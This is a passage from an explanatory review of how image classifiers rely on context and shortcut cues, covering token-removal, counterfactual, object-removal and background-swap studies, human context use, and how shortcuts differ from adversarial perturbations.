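A transformer mixes information between patches, so its final background cells may contain evidence that came from the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid this difficulty by removing patches before the mixing starts. They remove one of a picture's 196 tokens at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct class falls:

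influence of a token = probability with all tokens − probability without that token

Dropping tokens also largely avoids the errors that a painted mask can cause. The researchers then divide the largest influence outside the box around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second measure uses average influences instead.

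Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same design on ImageNet's validation pictures, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered almost the whole picture. The first transformer was trained with labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were trained partly without them. On the 26,317 remaining pictures that all three classified correctly, the mean ratio was 0.64 for the transformer trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The training method thus affected how much the transformers relied on context. The ratios varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations about as large as the means or larger.

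The mean ratios were higher, at 0.83 to 0.94, on the 12,458 pictures that at least one model misclassified. The method also flagged pictures with watermarks. In a separate test on mammograms, it found cases where a network had used fatty tissue outside the breast.

A high ratio measures reliance on whatever lies outside the box, which isn't always a shortcut. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest ratios for all three transformers, between 2.56 and 4.99. The box for a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, and a ping-pong ball may fill only one patch. Kang and colleagues looked at several hundred pictures with high ratios and attributed many of the ratios to tiny objects, inconsistent boxes and overlapping classes. For example, the box contains a few plants in one picture of rapeseed and the whole field in another.

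Low ratios can also mislead, because removing one token at a time underestimates any cue that covers many patches. If a kerb runs through 14 tokens, removing one leaves 13 that still show a kerb, so the probability may hardly change even if the transformer relies heavily on kerbs.

No one has labelled the real shortcuts in these pictures, so the researchers could only compare token removal with other methods. One of these adds noise to the object or to its surroundings and measures which lowers the probability more. On 4,375 pictures, it agreed with token removal in 60% to 80% of cases about whether the model relied mainly on context. Agreement with Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, was much weaker, with a correlation of at most 0.33 between ratios computed from the two methods. Removing the 20 most influential tokens lowered the probability of the correct class about twice as much as removing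 the 20 that Grad-CAM marked most strongly. This comparison favours token removal, which picks tokens by how much their removal lowers the probability.

### Counting edits that change the answer

Token removal shows which parts of a picture the classifier relies on, but a person still has to identify what those parts show. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* automates this step by using a second model to divide each picture into named segments, such as "rock" or "tree". A program then edits one segment at a time, for example by blurring it or by having an image generator replace it. If the classifier's answer changes, the edited picture is called a counterfactual. The program counts how often editing segments with each name produces a counterfactual.

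In a collection of sports pictures, all the training pictures of climbing showed natural rock walls, whereas the test pictures showed indoor climbing walls. A small network correctly classified 99.4% of the training pictures but only 21.4% of the test pictures. The likely reason was visible in the table for "climbing", which used only the training pictures. Segments called "rock" accounted for 46.2% of the edits that changed the answer, compared with 11.7% for "tree", the next most frequent name. The researchers also replaced the water in ImageNet pictures of rowing boats with grass, which changed a ResNet-50's answer for 68.8% of the river segments and 71.5% of the sea segments.

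The result was less clear when the researchers planted a rare cue. They watermarked 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horse and zebra pictures, or 5% of the whole set, and trained a network on it. Editing the watermark changed the network's answer in only 1.2% of the pictures, so trees, grass and fences ranked higher. When the researchers counted, for each kind of segment, only the pictures in which the program had detected it, the watermark ranked first at 24.5%, but barely ahead of "banner" at 23.8% and "rock" at 21.7%.

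The program found the watermarks only because the researchers had set the segmentation model to detect them. A standard segmentation model with 133 labels has none for watermarks. The tables can reveal an unexpected cue only if the segmentation model can already label it. The edits may also change more than intended. When the generator replaced water with grass, it sometimes altered the faces of people in the boat or added text to the picture.

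### Reading concepts from a network's weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts inside a vision transformer without editing any pictures. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's calculations with only a few units active at a time. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept, such as wheels or graffiti. A person identifies the concept by looking at the pictures that activate the unit most. The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly one concept promotes another, and the researchers call the map of these connections a concept circuit.

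To find shortcuts for a class, they first pick the concept that most influences the class score. For every other concept, they then compare how strongly it is connected to the first with how often both are active in pictures of the class. A strong connection with rare joint activity suggests a shortcut. If the connection is strong and both are often active together, they call the other concept "causal".

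The published results cover two classes. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found with a different method. The agreement is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many other concepts the rule would flag across the 1,000 classes, or how many of them would be real shortcuts.

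Chen and colleagues tested separately whether the connections affect the transformer's answers. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts with their average values. This lowered accuracy from 60% to 22% for CLIP, a model trained on pictures with text, and from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained with labels. Replacing random concepts had little effect. On Waterbirds, they switched off the concepts that differed between pictures with land and water backgrounds. This raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48% to 71% and lowered accuracy on landbirds in front of land from 98% to 95%.

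The discovery rule has two weaknesses. First, the researchers warn that a large weight between two concepts that are rarely active together can be interference rather than a real connection. They correct for this when they build the circuit, but the discovery rule searches for the same pattern, so some false alarms are likely. Second, the rule treats a cue that is common in the class as causal. If 80% of the car pictures contained kerbs, as in the invented training set above, the rule would count a strong connection from "kerb" to "car" as causal. It works better for cues like feeders, which appear in a minority of hummingbird pictures.

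### Can a person find an unknown cue from explanations?

In the examples so far, either the cue was easy to see or the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the cue may be hard to see and researchers may not know what to look for. They added one cue to the training pictures of a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

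The researchers then took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to the class with the planted cue. They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the cue, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as clean. They therefore knew which networks used the shortcut before they tested any explanation.

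They examined three types of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels important to a prediction. Concept tests measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Influence rankings list the training images that affected a prediction most.

When the researchers knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the heatmaps did highlight it, but those of clean networks often did too. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For the simplest type of heatmap on the dog pictures, the average similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean networks. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Concept tests gave fewer false alarms, but neither they nor the heatmaps reliably detected the blurred background.

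If the cue is unknown, a person may look only at pictures that don't contain it, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The researchers compared heatmaps from clean and shortcut-reliant networks on such pictures and concluded that they gave no sign of the problem. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four types of heatmap, the average similarity between the two kinds of network was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or slightly above weak on the paper's own scale. The heatmaps did differ, but someone with only one network could not see this because they would have no clean network to compare it with.

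Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Clean, warning | Shortcut, warning |
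|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test tended to reject the faulty classifier. Without a warning, those with heatmaps or concept tests rated it one point lower than the clean one, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and an engineer could easily have put the classifier into use.

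Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the earlier measures were hard to interpret. In their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored about as well as ideal ones on some of those measures. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a program, in place of a human reader, to tell the two types apart from their explanations. They used 70 networks of each type for training and tested the program on the other 60.

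On simple computer-drawn shapes, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influence rankings, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time on pictures from the affected class that didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people cannot see. This finding is consistent with the user study, but it offers auditors little practical help so far, because the program had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the same cue was already known.

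The source tag on the horse pictures was easier to detect than the unknown cues in these tests because it was clearly visible and appeared in the pictures being inspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues used heatmaps as one of three criteria and checked the results on new photographs. The findings of Adebayo and colleagues count most strongly against concluding from a few normal-looking heatmaps that a classifier has no shortcuts.

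### Requirements of the methods

The methods have different requirements, and only some test the cue without the object, which is required before calling the cue harmful.

| Method | Annotation | Access to the classifier | Human work | Cue tested without the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap clustering | Class labels | Values in every layer | Looking through clusters | Only by a separate edit, such as the tag on the Ferrari |
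| PCA of class scores | Class labels | Features before the last layer | 13 hours for ImageNet, plus collecting photographs | Yes, on real photographs |
| Token removal | Boxes around objects | Output probabilities, and the ability to drop tokens | Examining pictures with high ratios | No |
| Counterfactual frequency tables | Named segments from another model | Answers only | Choosing the segments and edits | No |
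| Concept circuits | Class labels | All weights, to train a transcoder | Naming the concepts | No |

An auditor who can only submit pictures to a supplier's classifier could use the frequency tables, or a BagNet as a proxy. The other methods need more access, but the auditor could apply them to a different network and then test the suspected cues on the supplier's classifier. Four classifiers shared errors on pictures of graffiti, which suggests that this would often work if the networks were trained on similar pictures.

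Removing a cue from an image and presenting it alone can lead to different conclusions about whether a classifier relies on it. If someone edits the kerb out of a picture of a parked car, the classifier may still predict "car" because of the wheels, even though the same kerb on an empty street would trigger "car". Conversely, replacing the water around a rowing boat may change the prediction even if water alone would never produce "rowing boat". Token removal and the frequency tables can therefore miss harmful cues and flag harmless ones.

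To apply the approach of Neuhaus and colleagues to the car classifier, one would find a component that responds to kerbs, sort a large collection of street photographs by how strongly it responds, and keep those without a car. Photographs of kerbs without cars are much easier to find than pictures of empty hummingbird feeders. A person would still have to check each one for a distant or partly hidden car, but would not have to outline anything.

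## Telling evidence from the object apart from evidence from its context

When a classifier labels an empty street "car", it has based the answer on context alone. This error doesn't show how much context contributed to the correct answers on pictures that did contain a car. Researchers can separate the contributions of the object and its context by comparing several versions of the same picture.

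### Four versions of one picture

Suppose someone photographs a car parked at a kerb and makes three edited copies: one without the kerb, one without the car and one without either. Each number below is invented and represents the classifier's score for "car" minus its score for "no car".

| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Car and kerb | 5 | car |
| Car alone | 3 | car |
| Kerb alone | 1 | car |
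| Neither | −4 | no car |

The classifier still outputs "car" for the copy with only the kerb, so in this picture the context is sufficient for that output and the car is not necessary. It also outputs "car" for the copy with only the car, so the car is sufficient too and the kerb is not necessary. The copy with neither is a control. If the classifier output "car" for that copy as well, the cause would not be the kerb but might be traces of the editing or a general bias towards "car".

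The kerb adds 2 to the score when the car is present (5 − 3) and 5 when the car is absent (1 − (−4)). The two numbers would be equal if the classifier added up separate evidence, but the kerb matters most when nothing else supports "car".

Every photograph of a car includes some surroundings, so researchers who remove them have to fill the space with something else. They have used black pixels, generated scenery and the backgrounds of other photographs. The choice can affect the result, as the mask over the garden spider did.

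### Removing one object at a time

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed single objects from COCO photographs and filled each hole with an inpainting network, which generates plausible scenery from the rest of the picture. They did not remove objects that covered 30% or more of the picture, because the network would have had to generate too much of the scene.

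Their classifier, built on the older network VGG-19, scored each of COCO's 80 classes separately, since one photograph can contain many objects. Its mean average precision was 0.60. Average precision measures how well the scores for a class rank photographs with the object above photographs without it, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

For a picture with a keyboard, the researchers made one copy without the keyboard and several copies that kept it but lacked one other object. A classifier that relies mainly on the keyboard should satisfy this inequality for every copy that kept it:

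score with the keyboard but without one other object ≥ score without the keyboard but with everything else

Averaged over the classes, at least one copy violated the inequality in 34% of cases. This count is strict, because a single low-scoring copy is enough for a violation. When Shetty and colleagues instead used the average score of the copies that kept the object, the rate was 24%.

In one picture of a desk, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 after they removed the keyboard and 1.99 after they removed the monitors but kept the keyboard. If the evidence adds up, the rest of the desk contributes equally to both scores and cancels out:

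contribution of the monitors − contribution of the keyboard = 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68

The monitors were stronger evidence for a keyboard than the keyboard itself. These scores exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If they are the values before conversion to probabilities, they correspond to about 99% and 88%. In that case, the classifier would have found the keyboard without the monitors, but it would also have reported a keyboard on a desk that had none.

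The "mouse" classifier had an average precision of 0.88 but violated the inequality in over 90% of cases. Computer mice usually appear with keyboards and monitors in COCO, so a classifier can rank the test pictures well by detecting monitors. Shetty and colleagues suggest that classifiers overuse context when an object is small or hard to detect and the object it usually appears with is easy to detect. The classifiers for zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look distinctive, had high average precision and few violations.

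The researchers also tested UperNet, a segmentation network. For each class, they compared the predicted area with the true area by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two areas divided by the total area they cover. Removing the cars from street scenes changed the IoU of the road by more than a set threshold in 21% of cases, and that of the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, removing the car made the network mark a sidewalk where there was none. The network used cars to help distinguish the road from other grey surfaces, much as a car classifier uses kerbs and roads to help find cars.

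Removing an armchair, however, tended to improve the segmentation of chairs and sofas, apparently because it resolved an ambiguity.

### Traces of the editing

An inpainted area may look slightly unnatural, and the classifier could be reacting to that rather than to the missing car. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) avoided inpainting networks for another reason. A network that has learned that insects sit on flowers may fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Likewise, if the keyboard were removed from the desk, the network could paint traces of one back in front of the monitors.

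Shetty and colleagues offer three replies. One is that removing an object affected a few classes and left most others unchanged, whereas editing traces should disturb all of them. This is a good argument against a general disturbance, but it is weaker for the road, because removing a car leaves traces on the surface that the network then has to classify.

They also flipped the mask used to remove an object horizontally and inpainted the flipped area, which left the object in the picture. The network's output was almost the same as for the original picture. This control addresses the objection directly, but the paper shows only a few example pictures and gives no count.

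The third reply uses unedited photographs. UperNet's IoU for the road was 0.86 in 258 pictures with cars and 0.68 in 149 pictures without. For the sidewalk, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. However, the two sets show different scenes, and part of the gap may come from the scenes without cars being harder. They may include country lanes with no clear edge, or squares where the road and the sidewalk have the same paving. A narrow sidewalk also loses more IoU than a wide one when the predicted edge is slightly wrong.

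A later study, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025), found signs that editing can even help a model. The researchers asked vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, to name an object in a scene. The models did slightly better when the object had been replaced with a generated one of the same kind than they did on the original photograph. The generated object may have been more typical of its kind, or traces of the editing may have made it stand out. The effects of context also appeared in staged photographs without inpainting, so editing traces cannot explain all of these effects.

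Researchers still use object removal, now with better image generators. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from driving scenes instead of blacking it out, because blacked-out areas look unlike anything in a model's training data. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) still excludes objects that cover more than 30% of the picture, and had people check pictures flagged for incomplete removal.

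The method can also show that a model isn't relying on a suspected shortcut. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a detector found seals on ice in 44 pictures. After the researchers replaced the seals with ice, it detected nothing in 36 of them, so in those pictures the seal was necessary for detection and the ice alone was not sufficient.

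### Training on the edited pictures

Shetty and colleagues also used the edited pictures for training. One version of the classifier learned from copies with a randomly chosen object removed from both the picture and its labels. Another had an extra loss term that penalised violations of the inequality. The table also includes results on UnRel, a collection of unedited photographs of objects in unusual situations.

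| Training | Precision, all COCO test pictures | Precision, pictures with one object | Violations | Precision, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Penalty for violations | 0.60 | 0.63 | 25% | 0.52 |

With the penalty, violations fell from 95% to 36% for "mouse" and from 58% to 28% for "keyboard". But the training optimised the same quantity that the test measured, on pictures edited in the same way. The version with random removal did better on unedited photographs, although it hardly reduced violations. The violation rate is therefore an imperfect guide to performance on real scenes.

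For segmentation, removing random objects lowered the mean IoU from 0.377 to 0.320, because the program often picked large objects such as beds, which inpaint badly. The best version mainly removed objects that the network already segmented well, penalised the network for still finding them, and reached a mean IoU of 0.385. With this version, removing cars affected the road in 9% of cases instead of 21%, and the sidewalk in 14% instead of 22%.

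This version also helps to estimate how much of the gap between streets with and without cars comes from the scenes themselves. Its IoU for the road was 0.86 with cars and 0.72 without, so the gap shrank only from 0.18 to 0.14, while the gap for the sidewalk shrank from 0.27 to 0.19. The measured dependence on cars for segmenting the road fell by more than half, but over three quarters of the road gap remained, so harder scenes probably explain a good part of the original gap.

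### Transplanted objects

Researchers can put an object where it doesn't belong instead of removing it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors by cutting objects out of COCO photographs, pasting them into other photographs and moving them across the scene in small steps.

A detector that had correctly found the furniture in a living room often missed an elephant pasted into the image. At one position it called the elephant a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it labeled a chair as a couch.

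The researchers then measured how often a pasted object changed the detection of the original objects in 29 pictures. With a fairly loose criterion for a match, this happened at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. Much of the effect therefore probably came from the pasted object hiding the others.

In one example that separates the object from its surroundings more clearly, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked everything outside the box around the cat, but it became "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. Those pixels had therefore caused the error. Putting random noise outside the box changed the label to "dog", so even meaningless surroundings could affect the result.

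Rosenfeld and colleagues mention the sharp edges of pasted objects as a possible cause. The inserted car patches raise the same difficulty. A pasted elephant also lacks its usual context and appears in a conflicting one, and the experiment doesn't show which of these misled the detector.

### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, cut out the objects, and pasted each one onto a background from another picture of the same class or of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have pasted edges, but only the same-class background helps predict the object's class. They also made background-only pictures by filling the object's place with repeated copies of a strip of the surroundings. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained either on all of ImageNet or on the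 nine classes alone.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the network trained on ImageNet, the same-class background lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and the random background lowered it by only 6.0 more. Without the same-class control, a reader might attribute the whole 19.9-point drop to misleading backgrounds. For the network trained on nine classes, the random background caused a larger further drop of 14.3 points. The researchers could not fully explain why training on ImageNet reduced the dependence on backgrounds. They found that training with finer classes reduced it slightly, while training on more pictures did not.

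The study also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier choose the background's class. This is a worst case, found by trying many backgrounds. The most misleading insect background had this effect on about half of the other objects. The paper also concludes that about 35% of pictures require their background, because the classifier got the original right but failed with a random background. That comparison includes errors caused by pasting, and it replaces a helpful background with a possibly misleading one instead of removing it, so the share of pictures in which the object alone would not have been enough is probably smaller.

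Among the ImageNet networks compared, the more accurate ones were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but the wrong background misled them less often. Training on images whose backgrounds came from randomly chosen classes raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and lowered it somewhat on the original images.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

*How Far Is Too Far?* repeats the background swap with all degrees of mismatch between object and background. It measures the mismatch by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the object's class and the class that the background came from. The paper tests 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, though many of these designs are several years old.

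Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch between object and background grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. For some backgrounds, however, mostly scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with the mismatch. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. When the object was replaced by inpainting, six representative models still picked its class from 1,000 classes in 13.3% of pictures on average.

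One of the transformers misclassified some images despite evidence from the object, with many individual patches indicating the correct class. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was still among the network's top five predictions.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested CLIP and similar models on images in which only the background changed, while the bird, its size and its position stayed the same. Accuracy varied with the background in all 12 comparisons. The researchers also measured how far the originally predicted class led its competitor. Swapping land for water or the reverse changed this lead 1.39 to 1.93 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type. So even a new background of the same type had a sizeable effect, and changing the type made the effect larger.

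In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested larger models such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL with yes-or-no questions. They took 50 questions about objects that fitted the scene, then replaced each with a question about a different object in the same picture. For example, they replaced a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field with one about a vehicle that was also there. The models' F1 scores fell from 96–100 to 58–61.

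Li and colleagues attribute the drop purely to context because the pictures were identical. But the questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller or less visible than the bat. On their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL 79.6. Context can still mislead models of this generation, but these tests don't isolate its effect as well as a background swap does.

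Removing the context can also lower one model's accuracy and raise another's. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL's accuracy at recognising objects fell from 91% in the full scene to 76% with the object alone, while LLaVA's rose from 62% to 71%.

### How people use context

People rely on context too, especially when the object is hard to see. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people COCO photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to name one marked object. Each experiment had 80 participants. When almost everything outside the object was hidden, participants correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the full scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about 66%, but by only 1.1 for the largest.

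Moderate blurring of the surroundings did not reduce the benefit of context, but heavy blurring removed it. This suggests that the rough appearance of the scene is enough for context to help.

Context can also mislead people. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), participants were worse at recognising objects floating in the air among things they rarely appear with than objects shown without any context. Making an object far too large for its scene also lowered accuracy, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

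Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, compared people with AlexNet on ImageNet pictures grouped into 127 classes. When only the object was visible, people were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%. When only the background was visible, the figures were 18.4% and 41.7%.

The network in the background test was trained on pictures with the objects blacked out, so its score measures how much information backgrounds contain, not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses. On the original 1,000 classes, a network trained on backgrounds got 14.4% of background pictures right, while one trained on whole pictures got 3.8%. The blacked-out boxes also revealed each object's size and proportions.

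Vision-language models seem to benefit from context under similar conditions. When Merlo and colleagues added moderate noise over the object, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacement objects that were unrelated to the scene. When the object clearly did not belong in the scene, adding noise to the surroundings improved the models' answers.

### When a context cue becomes a fault

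Some labels depend on context by definition. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a silver hoop that could be a ring or a bracelet. A viewer can tell which it is only by comparing it with something of known size beside it. Similarly, a stethoscope may touch both a doctor and a patient, and their positions relative to it indicate who is who. A classifier that used only the object would be worse at these tasks.

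Even for cars, context is legitimate evidence in the right amount. In the invented training set of 1,000 street pictures, a kerb multiplied the odds of a car by 4. If the kerb and the view of the roadway provide independent evidence, the odds multiply:

odds of a car = odds before × factor for the kerb × factor for what is visible on the road

Suppose fog leaves only a dark shape, which is twice as common in pictures with a car as in those without. The odds of a car are then 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, or a probability of 89%, compared with 67% without the kerb. Now suppose the roadway is in plain view and empty, which is 100 times as common in pictures without a car as in those with one. The odds are then 1 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, or a probability of about 4%. The kerb multiplies the odds by 4 in both cases, but a car remains unlikely when the street is clearly empty.

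This suggests that a classifier is wrong to let a context cue determine its answer when the picture clearly shows whether the object is there. It is also wrong to give the cue more weight than the cue's real link with the object justifies in the place where people use the classifier. In a city where kerbs are equally common with and without cars, a kerb should multiply the odds of a car by 1, leaving them unchanged.

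The criterion is narrower than Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful cue. If the shape in the fog turns out to be a large bin, the kerb has helped to cause a false positive, but a careful person could have made the same mistake. A careful person would not make the keyboard classifier's mistake if the desk in front of the monitors is plainly bare, or miss a clearly visible road when the cars are gone, as a segmentation network might.

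A plant pot is a harder case. When Shetty and colleagues removed the plant, the segmentation of the pot was affected in 50% of cases, more than twice the rate for roads after cars were removed. The network often relabelled the pot as a trash can. The researchers nevertheless call this dependence reasonable and harmless, because a pot without its plant looks more like a trash can.

By the criterion, they are right if the pot is a plain cylinder that people can't identify either, because the plant is then good evidence of what the container is for. They are wrong if the pot is terracotta with a saucer underneath and people still recognise it at once. The 50% includes both kinds of pot, and the researchers did not ask people to name the containers in the edited pictures.

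A full test would also include a trash can with a shrub growing behind it. If the network classifies a clearly recognisable can as a pot, it is using the plant as a shortcut.

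## How shortcut patches differ from adversarial perturbations

When a network mistakes a trash can for a pot because of the shrub behind it, a person can see what went wrong, but some errors can't be explained by looking at the picture. The best-known cause of these is an adversarial perturbation, a change computed to make a network give a wrong answer and often too small for people to notice. A kerb and a perturbation can both change a classifier's answer from "no car" to "car", but a defence against one may have no effect on the other.

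To tell shortcut patches from adversarial perturbations, it helps to ask whether the cue occurred in ordinary pictures or someone computed it against a model, and whether a person can name it.

| | A person can name the cue | A person cannot name the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Found in ordinary pictures | Semantic shortcut, such as a kerb | Camera trace, such as the marks of JPEG compression |
| Computed against a model | Adversarial patch | Adversarial perturbation |

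An adversarial patch, as described in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017), is a visible region of an image whose content is optimised to force a chosen prediction. It is the hardest case to classify because people notice it and might call it a sticker, but its pattern may not depict anything they can name.

### Computing a change and copying a patch

The formal definition of a perturbation starts from the loss, the number that ordinary training tries to lower. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider the highest loss that any permitted change to a picture can cause. With a limit on the size of the change, this is:

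loss under attack = max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The change δ has one number for each pixel value, ‖δ‖ is its overall size, and ε is the limit on that size. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that brings the loss to this maximum or close to it. Researchers measure size in several ways. In one experiment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

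A copied kerb patch does not fit this definition. It changes only 289 of the 16,000 pixels in a street picture, or 1.8%, but it can change each of them by the full difference between a kerb and the road surface. Its content also comes from a photograph, and Rosenzweig and colleagues say they "neither change nor optimize" their patches. They regard this as the main difference between their method and most adversarial attacks.

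The patches were chosen by their BagNet scores, so a model was involved, but the choice was limited to pieces of existing street pictures. A computed perturbation can be any pattern within the limit, including one no camera has ever recorded. A successful perturbation therefore shows that a misleading picture exists close to the original, while a successful kerb patch shows that a misleading cue already exists on real streets, although the copied patch may be in an unusual place.

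### Camera traces

A cue can come from ordinary pictures and still be invisible. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint marks that cameras and image processing leave in pixels, which depend on settings such as JPEG quality, sharpening, exposure time and focal length. People photograph different subjects in different ways, so these settings can help predict the subject. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

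The association between class and JPEG settings is weak in ImageNet. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, it was 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the larger version. Networks pretrained on the larger version were more sensitive to the settings, but the two versions differ in many other ways.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The setting was therefore unrelated to the class at p = 0% and the same for every picture in a class at p = 100%.

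As p rose, a ResNet-50 became more sensitive to JPEG settings. To measure this, the researchers assigned each test picture the class of the most similar labelled pictures, once when only pictures of the correct class shared its JPEG setting and once when only pictures of other classes did. The gap between the two accuracies grew with p. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test pictures but raised it on test pictures with the same artificial link. Similarly, kerbs help a classifier recognise cars only where the two appear together.

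The network also became better at recognising how much a picture had been resized and which company made the camera, although the researchers had linked only the JPEG setting to the class. It seems to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures. A stronger link between subject and camera settings again made the settings interfere more with recognition.

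If a developer took all the pictures of cars with one camera and all the pictures of empty streets with another, a network could learn to tell the cameras apart instead of recognizing cars. Looking for background objects such as kerbs and trash cans would not reveal this. Much of the evidence that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was probably of this kind.

### The argument that perturbations exploit real features

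Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations work for a similar reason. Ordinary pictures, they say, contain patterns that predict the class but are too faint or intricate for people to recognise. A network learns these patterns because they lower the loss, and a perturbation reverses them.

They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

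average of y · f(x) > 0

It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even after the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In pictures with a car, each of the 16,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter or darker than usual, following a fixed pattern, and in pictures without a car the pattern is reversed. The pixels also vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single pixel is almost useless. But a network can average all the pixels, counting those that should be darker as negative:

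average with a car = 0.01

average without a car = −0.01

random variation of the average = 0.2 / √16,000 ≈ 0.0016

The average is almost always on the correct side of zero. Changing every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern moves the average from 0.01 to −0.01 and reverses the answer, although the picture looks the same. A kerb that is 0.3 brighter than the road would still be at least 0.26 brighter after the same change. The kerb is therefore a robust feature by this definition, which requires only that small changes do not remove the cue and does not require the cue to belong to the object.

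### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

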